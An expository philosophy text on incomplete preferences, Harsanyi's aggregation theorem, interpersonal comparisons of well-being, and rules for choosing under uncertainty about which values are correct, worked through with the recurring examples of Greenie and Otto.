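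But Greenie also knows that she would have no preference if she could see inside. If the coin landed heads, she would be comparing biology with slightly better-paid banking, and if it landed tails, banking with slightly better-paid biology. Either way, her informed self would be happy for her to take the left envelope. Hare uses the term "deferentialism" for the view that she may adopt her informed self's attitude. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a case with higher stakes. You have no preference between saving one person in three hours and saving a different person in two and a half, and you don't know which person is in which situation. On the deferentialist view, you needn't choose the quicker rescue.

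Deferentialism will appeal to anyone who holds a reflective standard, since such a standard gives authority to informed selves. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a principle that supports the same verdict, which is that an option is permissible if, however the world turns out, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They compare Hare's case with one in which a single box holds one of the two prizes and a person can take it with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar in the single-box case, because she gets the same prize either way. Hare's case has two boxes, and the one that comes with the dollar holds a different prize from the other.

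They also reject the argument that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and there is no reason to take the left one. In their example, a man has lost all his clothes in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to each box.

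| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher + suit + $1 | Casual voucher + $1 |
| Left | Casual voucher + suit | Suit voucher |

The boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, but only the right box has the dollar. He very strongly prefers a casual voucher with a suit to anything else, because together they would let him dress for every occasion. Only the left box can give him both, so he should take it. Adding up reasons item by item gives the wrong answer because it ignores the value of having the two together.

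The example is a good warning, but it depends on the suit being worth more with one voucher than with the other, whereas Greenie's €500 is welcome with either career. Francis and Gustafsson suggest comparing the envelopes on the features that make the careers hard to compare. Suppose biology is more fulfilling and banking pays more. The left envelope gives the more fulfilling career on heads and the right envelope does on tails, by the same amount, so neither envelope is better for fulfilment. The differences in pay would also cancel out, except that the €500 bonus makes the right envelope better on pay.

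They also argue that people shouldn't always adopt attitudes that they know their informed selves would have. Suppose one bet pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails. An informed person would certainly prefer one of the bets, but someone who hasn't seen the coin should be indifferent. Jill's case supports their argument, since her informed self would certainly prefer some other drug to drug A. A deferentialist can reply that Jill should defer only when her informed self has *no* preference, but the deferentialist then has to explain why a lack of preference deserves more deference than a preference.

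Francis and Gustafsson's direct argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence and lets us ignore, when comparing two gambles, any state in which they have the same outcome. It also assumes that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every way, it doesn't matter which side of a fair coin leads to which outcome. Suppose unemployment is worse than either career in every way, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

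| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | Banking | Unemployment |
| 2 | Unemployment | Banking | Biology |
| 3 | Banking | Unemployment | Biology |
| 4 | Banking | Biology | Unemployment |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that unemployment and one of the careers trade places, so Greenie should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 differ only in which career comes in state 1 and which in state 2. So she should also be indifferent between the left envelope and a version of it with the careers swapped. The right envelope is that swapped version plus €500 whichever way the coin lands, so it is better than the left.

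This won't persuade someone who rejects the sure-thing principle because of the Allais paradox. Still, the verdict seems right, because the bonus doesn't reduce Greenie's chances of either career, and the argument for refusing it relies on a kind of deference that would mislead Jill.

### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a similar case to argue that there are no incomparable lives or outcomes. Suppose Greenie's friend Otto also finds biology and banking incomparable. A coin toss will determine both their careers, and someone must choose between two lotteries.

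| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Greenie: biology; Otto: banking | Greenie: banking; Otto: biology |
| Matching | Greenie: biology + €500; Otto: biology | Both: banking |

1. If two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable. So each split outcome is incomparable with both having biology and with both having banking.
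2. A small enough improvement doesn't change this, so adding Greenie's €500 leaves the outcomes incomparable.
3. Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. No matching outcome is better than any split outcome, so the matching lottery isn't better.
4. Personal Good: if one lottery gives everyone chances at least as good as another does, and gives someone better chances, it is better overall. Otto has an even chance of each career in both lotteries. So does Greenie, but the matching lottery adds €500 to her biology career. So the matching lottery is better.

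The last two steps contradict each other, and Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the two careers can't be incomparable. Taking the right envelope in Hare's case doesn't avoid this argument. Negative Dominance allows the right envelope to be better, because biology with €500 is better than biology without it, even though these outcomes occur on different sides of the coin. The argument also applies to views on which a life can be incomparable with never existing, because non-existence can take the place of banking.

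Someone who wants to keep incomparability could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. They may prefer a coin toss that makes two people equally well off or equally badly off to a toss that gives a slightly larger benefit to just one of them, even though the unequal toss gives each person better prospects. But this objection has little to do with incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues think they can usually adapt their example so that the lottery Personal Good favours is no less equal than the other.

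It is more natural to give up Negative Dominance, as an example from Francis and Gustafsson illustrates. A new employee can accept $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday, or toss a coin for either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects. If she values money and holidays linearly, she should take the sure offer, even if she finds it incomparable with each of the other packages. A set of utility functions gives this result because the sure offer has higher expected utility than the toss on every function, though different functions rank different packages above it.

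Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that the conflict is quite general. Incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance, given a rich enough range of outcomes and some plausible background assumptions. Lederman explores a theory that keeps Negative Dominance but drops independence, and so gives up the set of utility functions in its usual form.

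Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker replacement for Negative Dominance. On every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery must be better than some outcome of the other, but it needn't be the same outcome each time. If biology is at least as good as banking, the matching lottery's heads outcome is better than either split outcome. If banking is better, its tails outcome is. The weaker principle therefore allows the matching lottery to be better. The drawback is that we must also reject Bales and colleagues' principle, because it too implies that the split lottery is no worse.

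Negative Dominance and Personal Good can conflict even when everything is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. In the first, one person has welfare −1. In the second, she has +1 and two new people have −1. In the third, all three have +1 and four new people have −1, and so on. The probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, so anyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if she does, but total welfare is −1 in every outcome. Reversing all the signs gives a lottery that is worse for each person but has a total of +1 in every outcome. According to Personal Good, the original lottery is better, but for a total utilitarian, Negative Dominance implies that it is not. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, which makes it less surprising that Negative Dominance should fail for Greenie and Otto.

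A defender of reflective standards has a further reason to give up Negative Dominance. On her view, biology and banking are incomparable for Greenie because Greenie's ideal self has no preference between them. A principle about lotteries can't give the ideal self a preference. At most, it could show that the ideal self is irrational to lack one, but the employee who takes the plain job offer violates Negative Dominance and doesn't seem irrational.

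## From individual ideal preferences to a social ranking

A town is deciding whether to turn a derelict dock into a wetland reserve, which Greenie would love, or a climbing hall, which Otto would prefer. Suppose each of them has an ideal self that ranks lotteries by how good they would be for that person, and that both rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms. To make its decision, the town still needs a single ranking for everybody.

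When ideal advisors only rank outcomes, Adler's conditions lead to the Unanimity Rule, which can't compare the reserve with the hall. Rankings of lotteries contain more information, because they show how large a risk someone would take to get what she wants. In 1955, Harsanyi used this information to prove the best-known theorem deriving a social ranking from individual preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

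The theorem has four premises:

- The same finite group of people exists in every outcome.
- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so a utility function represents it.
- The social ranking of lotteries also satisfies those axioms.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good. If everyone finds one at least as good as the other and someone strictly prefers it, it is better.

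It follows that the social ranking goes by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. A constant may be added, but it makes no difference to the ranking.

The dock example shows how the proof works for two people. Suppose leaving the site derelict has utility 0 for both Greenie and Otto. Bat boxes are worth 1 to Greenie and 0 to Otto, a table-tennis table is worth 0 to Greenie and 1 to Otto, and the reserve is worth 5 to Greenie and 1 to Otto.

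1. Set the social utility of the derelict site at 0. Call the social utility of the bat boxes w₁ and that of the table w₂. Both are positive, because each option pleases one person and leaves the other indifferent.
2. Consider a lottery with a 1/6 chance of the reserve and a 5/6 chance of the derelict site. Its expected utility is 5/6 for Greenie and 1/6 for Otto.
3. A lottery with a 5/6 chance of the bat boxes and a 1/6 chance of the table has the same expected utilities, so Greenie and Otto are both indifferent between the two lotteries.
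4. By the Pareto principle, the lotteries are equally good for society. So 1/6 of the reserve's social utility equals 5/6 of w₁ plus 1/6 of w₂, and the reserve's social utility is 5w₁ + w₂.

The Pareto principle makes social utility depend only on how well each person can expect to do, and the axioms for the social ranking make this dependence linear, even though adding up utilities isn't one of the premises.

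The proof is easy here because some options please one person without affecting the other. *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that every combination of utilities has a corresponding outcome. General proofs don't need this assumption. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired in several ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

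Harsanyi escapes Arrow's impossibility result because he considers only one set of individual preferences. Arrow's Independence condition limits how the social ranking may change when people's preferences change, and Harsanyi's theorem leaves open what would happen to the weights in that case.

### Six to five, or seven to eight

Suppose the climbing hall is worth 2 to Greenie and 3 to Otto. If both weights are 1, the reserve has the higher total, 6 to 5. But a utility scale has no natural unit, so we can double all of Otto's utilities without changing his preferences.

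| Option | Greenie | Otto | Sum | Otto, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve (x) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Climbing hall (y) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Now the hall wins by 8 to 7. Otto would still accept and refuse the same gambles, and nothing about the dock has changed. With the original scales, the reserve is better if 5w₁ + w₂ > 2w₁ + 3w₂, that is, if Otto's weight is less than one and a half times Greenie's. The theorem doesn't determine whether it is. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out, no theorem of this kind can guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales have a meaning beyond representing each person's preferences.

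Equal weights require two more assumptions. The first is an interpersonal comparison, for example that the bat boxes benefit Greenie exactly as much as the table benefits Otto. The second is impartiality, which requires society to be indifferent about which of two people gets a given benefit. Together they make the bat boxes and the table equally good for society, so w₁ = w₂. Most people who want a social ranking will accept impartiality. The comparison is harder to justify, because Greenie and Otto each have preferences about their own lives, and their rankings don't show whose benefit is larger.

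### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi tried to get the comparison from extended preferences, which rank lives that belong to different people, such as being Greenie, with her tastes, in a town with a reserve, and being Otto, with his tastes, in a town with a climbing hall. Someone with preferences over lotteries of such lives would have one utility function for both people, and therefore a common scale. Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each person in society. If she maximised expected utility on this scale, she would rank societies by average utility, which gives everyone equal weight.

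This method gives a single answer only if all observers have the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought they would once they took into account what had caused people's tastes. For example, one person may prefer adventure and another quiet. A full description of each life would include the upbringing that produced the taste, and Harsanyi argued that both people would rank the lives the same way if they had these descriptions.

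Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use an example from Broome to show why this doesn't follow. Olga, who values understanding more than money, would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking. Neil, who values money more, has the opposite preference. Describing the causes of these tastes in more detail needn't change either preference, because Olga's upbringing still shapes how she ranks the fuller descriptions.

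Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two other faults in Harsanyi's empathy-based account. An observer is supposed to imagine having another person's attributes, but she may be unable to have some of them and still be herself. If she couldn't have had different parents, for instance, she can't fully put herself in the place of someone who did. She might also prefer one life to another for the wrong kind of reason, such as preferring on moral grounds to be a poor but honest clerk rather than a rich swindler, even though the swindler is better off.

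Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. The observer considers what she would want for the other person out of care and concern for him, rather than whose life she would rather have. She also uses her judgments about well-being. Adler allows sympathetic observers to disagree, and the resulting ranking can leave some pairs of lives unranked.

Greaves and Lederman are less worried about whether it makes sense to prefer being someone else. Just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing she will stay sick, she can prefer being Otto while knowing she isn't. But they object that a judgment about who is better off is a belief, so if Adler's comparisons depend on such judgments, they don't come from preferences alone. This is a problem for a reflective standard, as it was for Shemmer's benevolent advisor, because the standard was supposed to explain what makes one life better than another.

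### A circle of lives

Greaves and Lederman's main argument applies even if extended preferences make sense and there is an acceptable way to combine them. Suppose the world could go in one of two ways, w or z, and Olga and Neil each prefer w for themselves. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, and would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w. If the ranking of lives respects both people's preferences about their own lives and everyone's unanimous preferences, it goes in a circle:

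Olga in w > Olga in z > Neil in w > Neil in z > Olga in w

Each person can have these preferences without being inconsistent. Olga could rank Neil's life in z first, then her own in w, her own in z, and Neil's in w. She would then rank Neil's life in z above his life in w, although he prefers w. She might do so because she thinks so little of a banker's ambitions that, if she had to have them, she would want them to be frustrated.

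Greaves and Lederman consider and reject three solutions. One lets the ranking follow other people's extended preferences even when they conflict with Neil's preferences about his own life, but then his informed preferences no longer determine what is good for him.

Alternatively, one could require that fully informed people never prefer a worse life to a better one, while still allowing them to disagree. If two of them disagree about which of two lives is preferable, those lives must then be incomparable. A single fully informed person who regarded education as a curse could prevent a life with more education from being better than an otherwise identical life with less. This requirement resembles the Unanimity Rule, and in a large population it would leave very few lives comparable.

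Finally, one could require that fully informed people agree. What Robert would prefer under ideal conditions could then depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her, because his preferences would have to match hers. The account would also be circular, because a life would be better if rational people preferred it, and their preferences would count as rational only if they matched what was better.

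The second way out seems the least bad for someone who already accepts incomplete rankings, but it won't help the town with its dock if anyone has unusual views about wetlands.

### Other ways to compare

Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a common scale in the structure of each person's preferences. We could give everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. At the dock, the reserve scores 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33, and the hall scores 2/5 + 1, or 1.4, so the hall wins. But suppose the town adds a swimming pool as an option, worth 10 to Otto on his original scale and nothing to Greenie. The reserve now scores 1.1 and the hall 0.7, so adding the pool reverses their order even though it changes neither the reserve nor the hall. Using the best and worst of all *possible* outcomes would prevent this, but it would also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake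 in life as a whole.

The other suggestion is that some people want things more than others do, and that these differences are basic facts. This fits ordinary speech better than rescaling does, since we say that one child wants a second scoop of ice cream more than another does. But someone still has to explain how to measure such differences.

The town may not need an exact comparison. Suppose it can establish only that a unit on Otto's original scale counts for between one and two times as much as a unit on Greenie's. The reserve and the hall are then incomparable, since their order reverses when the ratio is one and a half. But a compromise worth 4 to Greenie and 2.5 to Otto ranks above both at every ratio in that range. Rough comparisons like this support a partial social ranking even when each person's own ranking is complete. People's own rankings may also have gaps, and *Agreement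 with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses versions of Harsanyi's result for people whose preferences require a set of utility functions.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism at all. A utilitarian wants to maximise total welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities only represent preferences between gambles. Suppose again that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. If two people each have a welfare of 49, their utilities are 7 and 7. If one has 100 and the other 9, their utilities are 10 and 3. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome, at 14 instead of 13, although total welfare is lower, at 98 instead of 109. So the sum gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, which classical utilitarians reject.

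Harsanyi's defenders, including Broome and Greaves, reply that differences in utility do measure differences in welfare. This reply is attractive if ideal preferences determine what is good for a person, because her choices between gambles show how much one improvement matters to her compared with another. But two people may benefit equally from the same outcomes and differ only in their attitudes to risk, in which case their utilities reflect those attitudes as well as their welfare.

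Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem is still valid. Anyone who accepts its premises has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of these utilities, whatever the utilities measure. Sen and Weymark's objection casts doubt on the claim that giving the utilities equal weight counts everyone's welfare equally.

### Tossing a coin for the medicine

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the expected-utility axioms to society. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that Greenie and Otto need equally. If giving it to Greenie is as good as giving it to Otto, the independence axiom implies that tossing a fair coin for it is just as good as giving it to Greenie. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Otto a chance.

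Diamond objects to the premise that the social ranking satisfies independence. The Pareto principle isn't at fault, since Otto prefers the coin toss and Greenie prefers to be given the medicine. One way to reject independence is to rank lotteries by multiplying the two people's expected utilities instead of adding them. If the medicine is worth 1 and going without it is worth 0, the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and giving the medicine to Greenie scores 0. But once the coin has landed in Greenie's favour, giving her the medicine still scores 0, so the rule recommends another toss. To avoid tossing again, society has to take into account the chance that Otto has already had.

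Harsanyi's defenders can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss may be better for Otto than losing because the doctor likes Greenie more. If so, the coin toss has better outcomes, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. This reply seems right if Otto's ideal self cares about being treated fairly. If neither person's ideal self cares how the doctor decided, the Pareto principle implies that fairness makes no difference. Someone who still thinks the toss is better must reject either independence for society or the Pareto principle.

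### When people disagree about the odds

The discussion so far assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem fails if people's preferences depend on their own subjective probabilities.

Suppose a scheme would give Greenie +1 and Otto −2 in a wet summer, and Greenie −2 and Otto +1 in a dry one. Greenie thinks the chance of a wet summer is 80 percent, and Otto thinks it is 20 percent. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the Pareto principle favours the scheme. With equal weights, however, the total is −1 in either case, so every expected-utility ranking with those weights ranks it below having no scheme. Like the bishop and the atheist in Mongin's example, Greenie and Otto agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

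On a reflective standard, the natural response is to correct people's beliefs before consulting their preferences. If ideal selves share all the relevant evidence and reason equally well, they may assign the same probabilities, and then at most one of them will favour the scheme. The drawback is that the social ranking can reject something that both actual people want. Those who think the same evidence can reasonably support different probabilities can instead restrict the Pareto principle to lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. This restricted principle is enough for Harsanyi's proof, which uses only lotteries with stated odds.

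### Karnofsky's future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, connects Harsanyi's theorem with the idea of an ethics that survives reflection. In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), he looks for a way of making decisions that would still seem right after a great deal of moral progress. He distinguishes such progress from the passage of time in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, so the relevant judges are people who have learned more and thought harder, whenever they live.

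His candidate combines utilitarianism with the view that every being capable of pleasure or suffering counts. Harsanyi's theorem supports only the first part, since it assumes a list of those who count. A companion essay, *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, argues that the aim of basing ethics on what others need and want, instead of on one's own preferences, makes Harsanyi's premises attractive, and that these premises lead to a weighted sum. One consequence is that giving a million similar people the same benefit is a million times as good as giving it to one of them.

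Karnofsky, in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, explains the argument with a choice of buttons:

- Button 1 gives one person a day at the beach.
- Button 2 gives a second person a few hours there.
- Button 3 saves the second person from a one-in-100-million risk of dying young.
- Button 1A has a one-in-100-million chance of giving 100 million people a day at the beach each.

The second person prefers button 2 to button 3, since people happily accept a larger risk when they drive a few miles to the beach. Nobody else is affected, so button 2 is better. Button 1 is better still, because a whole day is a bigger benefit. Karnofsky claims that button 1A is just as good as button 1, so button 1A is better than button 3. He then removes the same tiny probability from both and concludes that 100 million days at the beach outweigh one early death.

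Karnofsky supports the step from button 3 to button 2 with the Pareto principle and the way people actually treat small risks. The step to button 1 requires an interpersonal comparison, though an easy one, that a day at the beach for one person is worth more than a few hours for another. To equate buttons 1 and 1A, he asks us to imagine 100 million people who don't know which of them would get the day at the beach. This assumes impartiality and that society should care only about each person's chances. Removing the common probability relies on independence for society, which Diamond rejects.

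Karnofsky admits he has no principled way to set the weights and uses ones that seem reasonable. He thinks most of his controversial conclusions would follow from any reasonable weights. This is plausible when one option helps a million times as many people as another, because changing the weights by a factor of ten doesn't change the answer. But in the dock example, changing them by a factor of two reverses it.

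He has more doubts about who counts and about the Pareto principle than about expected utility. Suppose one person has made a promise to another. Breaking it would give the first person a utility of 50 and the second 10, while keeping it would give them 10 and 20. Now suppose instead that they find a useful object that neither has promised to the other. Their utilities would be 49.9 and 10 if the first person kept the object, and 10.1 and 20 if the second did. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle and thinks the first person should have the object must conclude that breaking the promise is better than keeping it. Breaking the promise is slightly better for the first person than having the object, keeping the promise is slightly worse for the first person than giving the object up, and the second person's utility is the same in each comparison.

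Karnofsky has reservations about this. He is much surer that breaking a promise is wrong, other things being equal, than that it tends to have bad consequences. He argues that an ethics centred on other people leads to something like utilitarianism. But he treats centring ethics on others as an appealing starting point, and leaves open whether the resulting ethics would survive reflection. He considers it the most credible candidate he knows of but also wants to show the reasons for doubting it. If his conviction about promises survived reflection and this ethics did not, his ideal self would reject the Pareto principle, and Harsanyi's theorem would no longer apply to that self's ranking.

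## Choosing when unsure what one would value on reflection

Karnofsky doesn't know whether his conviction about promises would survive reflection, and most people are similarly unsure about some of their values. They may be willing to do what their ideal selves would want, but they can only guess what that is.

Suppose Greenie has inherited some money and can either build a rural clinic or buy a wetland to protect it. She thinks that on ideal reflection she would conclude either that nature matters only for what it does for humans (the people verdict) or that the animals in the wetland also matter for their own sake (the wildlife verdict). Each verdict gives her an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Suppose for now that she can measure the value of outcomes under both verdicts on one scale.

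| Option | Verdict 1: people (probability 0.6) | Verdict 2: wildlife (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clinic | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: wetland | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

One natural proposal is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. Greenie multiplies each option's value on each verdict by the probability of that verdict and adds the results. The clinic scores higher, 6 to 4.8. The zeros only mark the worse option on each verdict. Adding a constant to a column would not change the ranking, because the rule depends only on differences in value.

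The choice does depend on how the size of differences on one verdict compares with the size of differences on the other. If Greenie doubles the wildlife verdict's scale, the wetland is worth 24 on that verdict. Its expected value is then 9.6, which is higher than the clinic's, even though each verdict still ranks the two options as before.

### Riedener's theorem

The best-developed argument for maximising expected value across axiologies comes from Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*. He asks which options are better in light of a person's uncertainty about value, and he answers with a relative of Harsanyi's theorem in which axiologies take the place of people. It has four premises:

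- There are finitely many axiologies. Each satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and ranks at least some options above others.
- The ranking in light of uncertainty satisfies the same axioms.
- Pareto: Harsanyi's Pareto principle holds, with every axiology that has some probability counting as a person.
- Consistency: if two options differ only in what happens on one axiology, a change in the probabilities of the axiologies can't reverse their order, as long as each still has some chance of being true.

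It follows that one option is better than another exactly when its expected value across the axiologies is higher.

The Pareto premise is easy to accept. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines Jane choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, which would make the dishes equally good, but she isn't certain, and if it does have value, the risotto is better. So Jane has a reason to order the risotto and none to order the foie gras.

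Consistency has the more technical role of helping to separate Greenie's probabilities from her values. Her totals of 6 and 4.8 could come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with values of 10 and 12, or from equal probabilities with values of 12 and 9.6, and her choices at her present level of uncertainty fit both. Riedener therefore also uses rankings of imaginary cases with other odds, such as one in which God picks the true axiology with a quantum device whose chances everyone knows. Suppose Greenie judges the clinic and the wetland equally good when the device gives the wildlife verdict a chance of 5/11. Then 6/11 of the clinic's lead on the people verdict equals 5/11 of the wetland's lead on the wildlife verdict, so the wetland's lead is 1.2 times as large, which matches values of 10 and 12. If she had judged them equally good at a chance of 5/17 instead, the values would have been 10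 and 24.

For Riedener, the comparison of values across axiologies is, by definition, whatever makes the ranking under uncertainty come out as expected value. That gives the rule a clear meaning, but it helps only someone who already has such a ranking. If Greenie can't say whether the balance point is 5/11 or 5/17, she can't work it out from the theorem, just as the town couldn't work out from Harsanyi's theorem how to weigh Greenie against Otto.

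The theorem also covers only some of the verdicts that reflection might reach. Greenie's ideal self might agree with Buchak about risk, and the theorem doesn't apply to that verdict because it violates independence. The theorem also doesn't apply to a verdict that forbids Ann to commit one murder even to prevent five, unless one can express the prohibition as a ranking of outcomes.

### Putting two verdicts on one scale

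Comparing the verdicts is easiest when they have something in common. Suppose the clinic would save ten lives and the wetland none, and both verdicts give a life the same value. On the wildlife verdict, the wetland's animals also matter as much as 22 lives. The clinic leads by 10 on the people verdict, and the wetland leads by 22 − 10 = 12 on the wildlife verdict, as in the original table. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, also think comparisons are easier to justify between theories of a similar type, such as egalitarian views that differ only in how much they dislike inequality.

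But someone could hold a version of the wildlife verdict on which everything, including human lives, matters twice as much. It would rank all options and gambles the same way, but the wetland's lead would be 24 instead of 12. Some philosophers count this as a separate axiology with its own probability. Greenie could then split her 0.4 evenly between the two versions, which gives the wetland 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 7.2 and makes it the better choice. On this approach she has to decide how probable each version is instead of how the scales compare, and it's hard to see what evidence could help her decide.

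If two verdicts share no unit, we can create one by rescaling each verdict so that its best available option gets 1 and its worst gets 0, as with the options for the dock. If the clinic and the wetland are the only options, each verdict then favors its preferred option by 1, so the more probable verdict always wins. A third option can change that, as the swimming pool did for the town. Suppose Greenie could also fence off the whole valley, which would cut several villages off from the nearest hospital. Before rescaling, this option scores −10 on the people verdict and 6 on the wildlife verdict.

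| Option | People, rescaled | Wildlife, rescaled | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wetland | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The wetland now wins because of an option Greenie would never choose. Another proposal rescales the verdicts so that their values have the same variance, a measure of spread, but it produces the same reversal here. Rescaling over all possible options would avoid the reversal, but it would give an axiology on which hardly anything matters the same stakes as any other.

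Some verdicts may not contain enough information to rescale. MacAskill calls a theory merely ordinal if it ranks options but gives no measure of how much better one is than another. A merely ordinal verdict could still be counted in a vote, for instance by the Borda rule with points weighted by probability, but it gives Greenie no differences in value to average.

Riedener (2015) argues in his thesis, *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, that one can usually compare values across axiologies, but that for some credible axiologies the comparison may only be rough. He extends his theorem to allow for rough comparisons. In Greenie's case, the clinic is better if the right scale for the wildlife verdict is less than 1.25 times the scale in the first table, and the wetland is better if it is more. If she can say only that the right scale is between 0.8 and 2 times the one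 in the table, the two options are incomparable.

A compromise can make the scale matter much less. Suppose Greenie could build a slightly smaller clinic and protect most of the wetland. This compromise is worth 9 on the people verdict and 11 on the wildlife verdict, so its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11 = 9.8. It remains the best of the three options whether the wildlife verdict's scale is a fifth of the original or thirteen times the original.

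### Rules that need no common scale

Greenie could instead follow the verdict she thinks most probable. She would then build the clinic whether the wetland is worth 12 or 24 on the wildlife verdict. But this rule depends on how she counts verdicts. Suppose she notices that the people verdict comes in two versions and gives each a probability of 0.3. They differ only in the value they give opera, which is irrelevant to her choice. The wildlife verdict is now the most probable, so by this rule she should buy the wetland.

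In a report for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd describes a repair that chooses the option most likely to be best. The clinic is best on both versions of the people verdict, so it wins again. Neither this rule nor the one it repairs would ever choose the compromise worth 9 and 11, because it isn't best on either verdict. That seems reckless, since choosing the compromise would give up a tiny amount on the people verdict to avoid a 40 percent chance of losing almost everything.

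Following the most probable verdict also conflicts with Riedener's premises. Suppose that on the people verdict, a and b are equally good and both better than c, while on the wildlife verdict, a is better than b, and b and c are equally good. By Pareto, a is better than b, and b is better than c. Continuity then requires a gamble between a and c to be better than b if the chance of c is small enough. But on the people verdict, every such gamble is worse than b, however small the chance of c, and Greenie is supposed to follow that verdict.

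Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this a kind of metaphor that was somewhat underspecified but seemed roughly right. If the delegates simply voted, Greenie's people delegates would win every time. He therefore has them bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives the less probable verdict some influence.

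This gives the delegates a reason to trade. Suppose Greenie must also decide whether to use a pesticide on the family farm. Using it is better by 2 on the people verdict and worse by 30 on the wildlife verdict. Without a deal, the people delegates expect 0.6 × (10 + 2) = 7.2 and the wildlife delegates expect 0.4 × (12 + 30) = 16.8. If they agree to build the clinic and not use the pesticide, the people delegates get 10 and the wildlife delegates get 30, so both sides gain. Each side only has to know which issue matters more on its own verdict. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops a version based on this kind of proportional chance, and uses the parliament as a general framework in which other approaches correspond to different voting rules.

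Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the idea more exact with a standard solution from bargaining theory. Measure each verdict's gain from what it would get without an agreement, raise each gain to the power of the verdict's probability, and choose the option with the highest product. Suppose Greenie can divide the money, each project's value is proportional to what she spends on it, and each verdict gets 0 if there is no agreement. If s is the clinic's share, the product is

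(10s)^0.6 × (12(1 − s))^0.4

which is highest when s = 0.6. Doubling the wildlife verdict's scale multiplies the product by the same number for every s, so Greenie still spends 60 percent on the clinic. Maximising expected value would have her spend everything on the clinic on the original scale and everything on the wetland on the doubled one.

Bargaining also gives less influence to improbable verdicts with enormous stakes than maximising expected value does. If Greenie gave a probability of one in a thousand to a verdict on which breeding ants is worth 10,000, breeding ants would have an expected value of at least 10, which is higher than the clinic's. An earlier version of the bargaining paper described its model as somewhat less prone to such results, though it tentatively concluded that maximising expected value was better overall. The later version leaves open whether bargaining is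 better than maximising expected value with rescaled verdicts.

One difficulty is that nobody knows what would happen if the bargainers failed to agree, because verdicts don't really bargain. Lloyd also objects that a moral view could lose money because it is cautious about risk, which does seem strange. Suppose that without an agreement a lottery would decide which verdict controls all the money, with a 60 percent chance for the people verdict. If that verdict is cautious, it will accept less than 60 percent of the money to avoid the chance of getting nothing. In Lloyd's example, which has the same probabilities, the cautious side gets only half.

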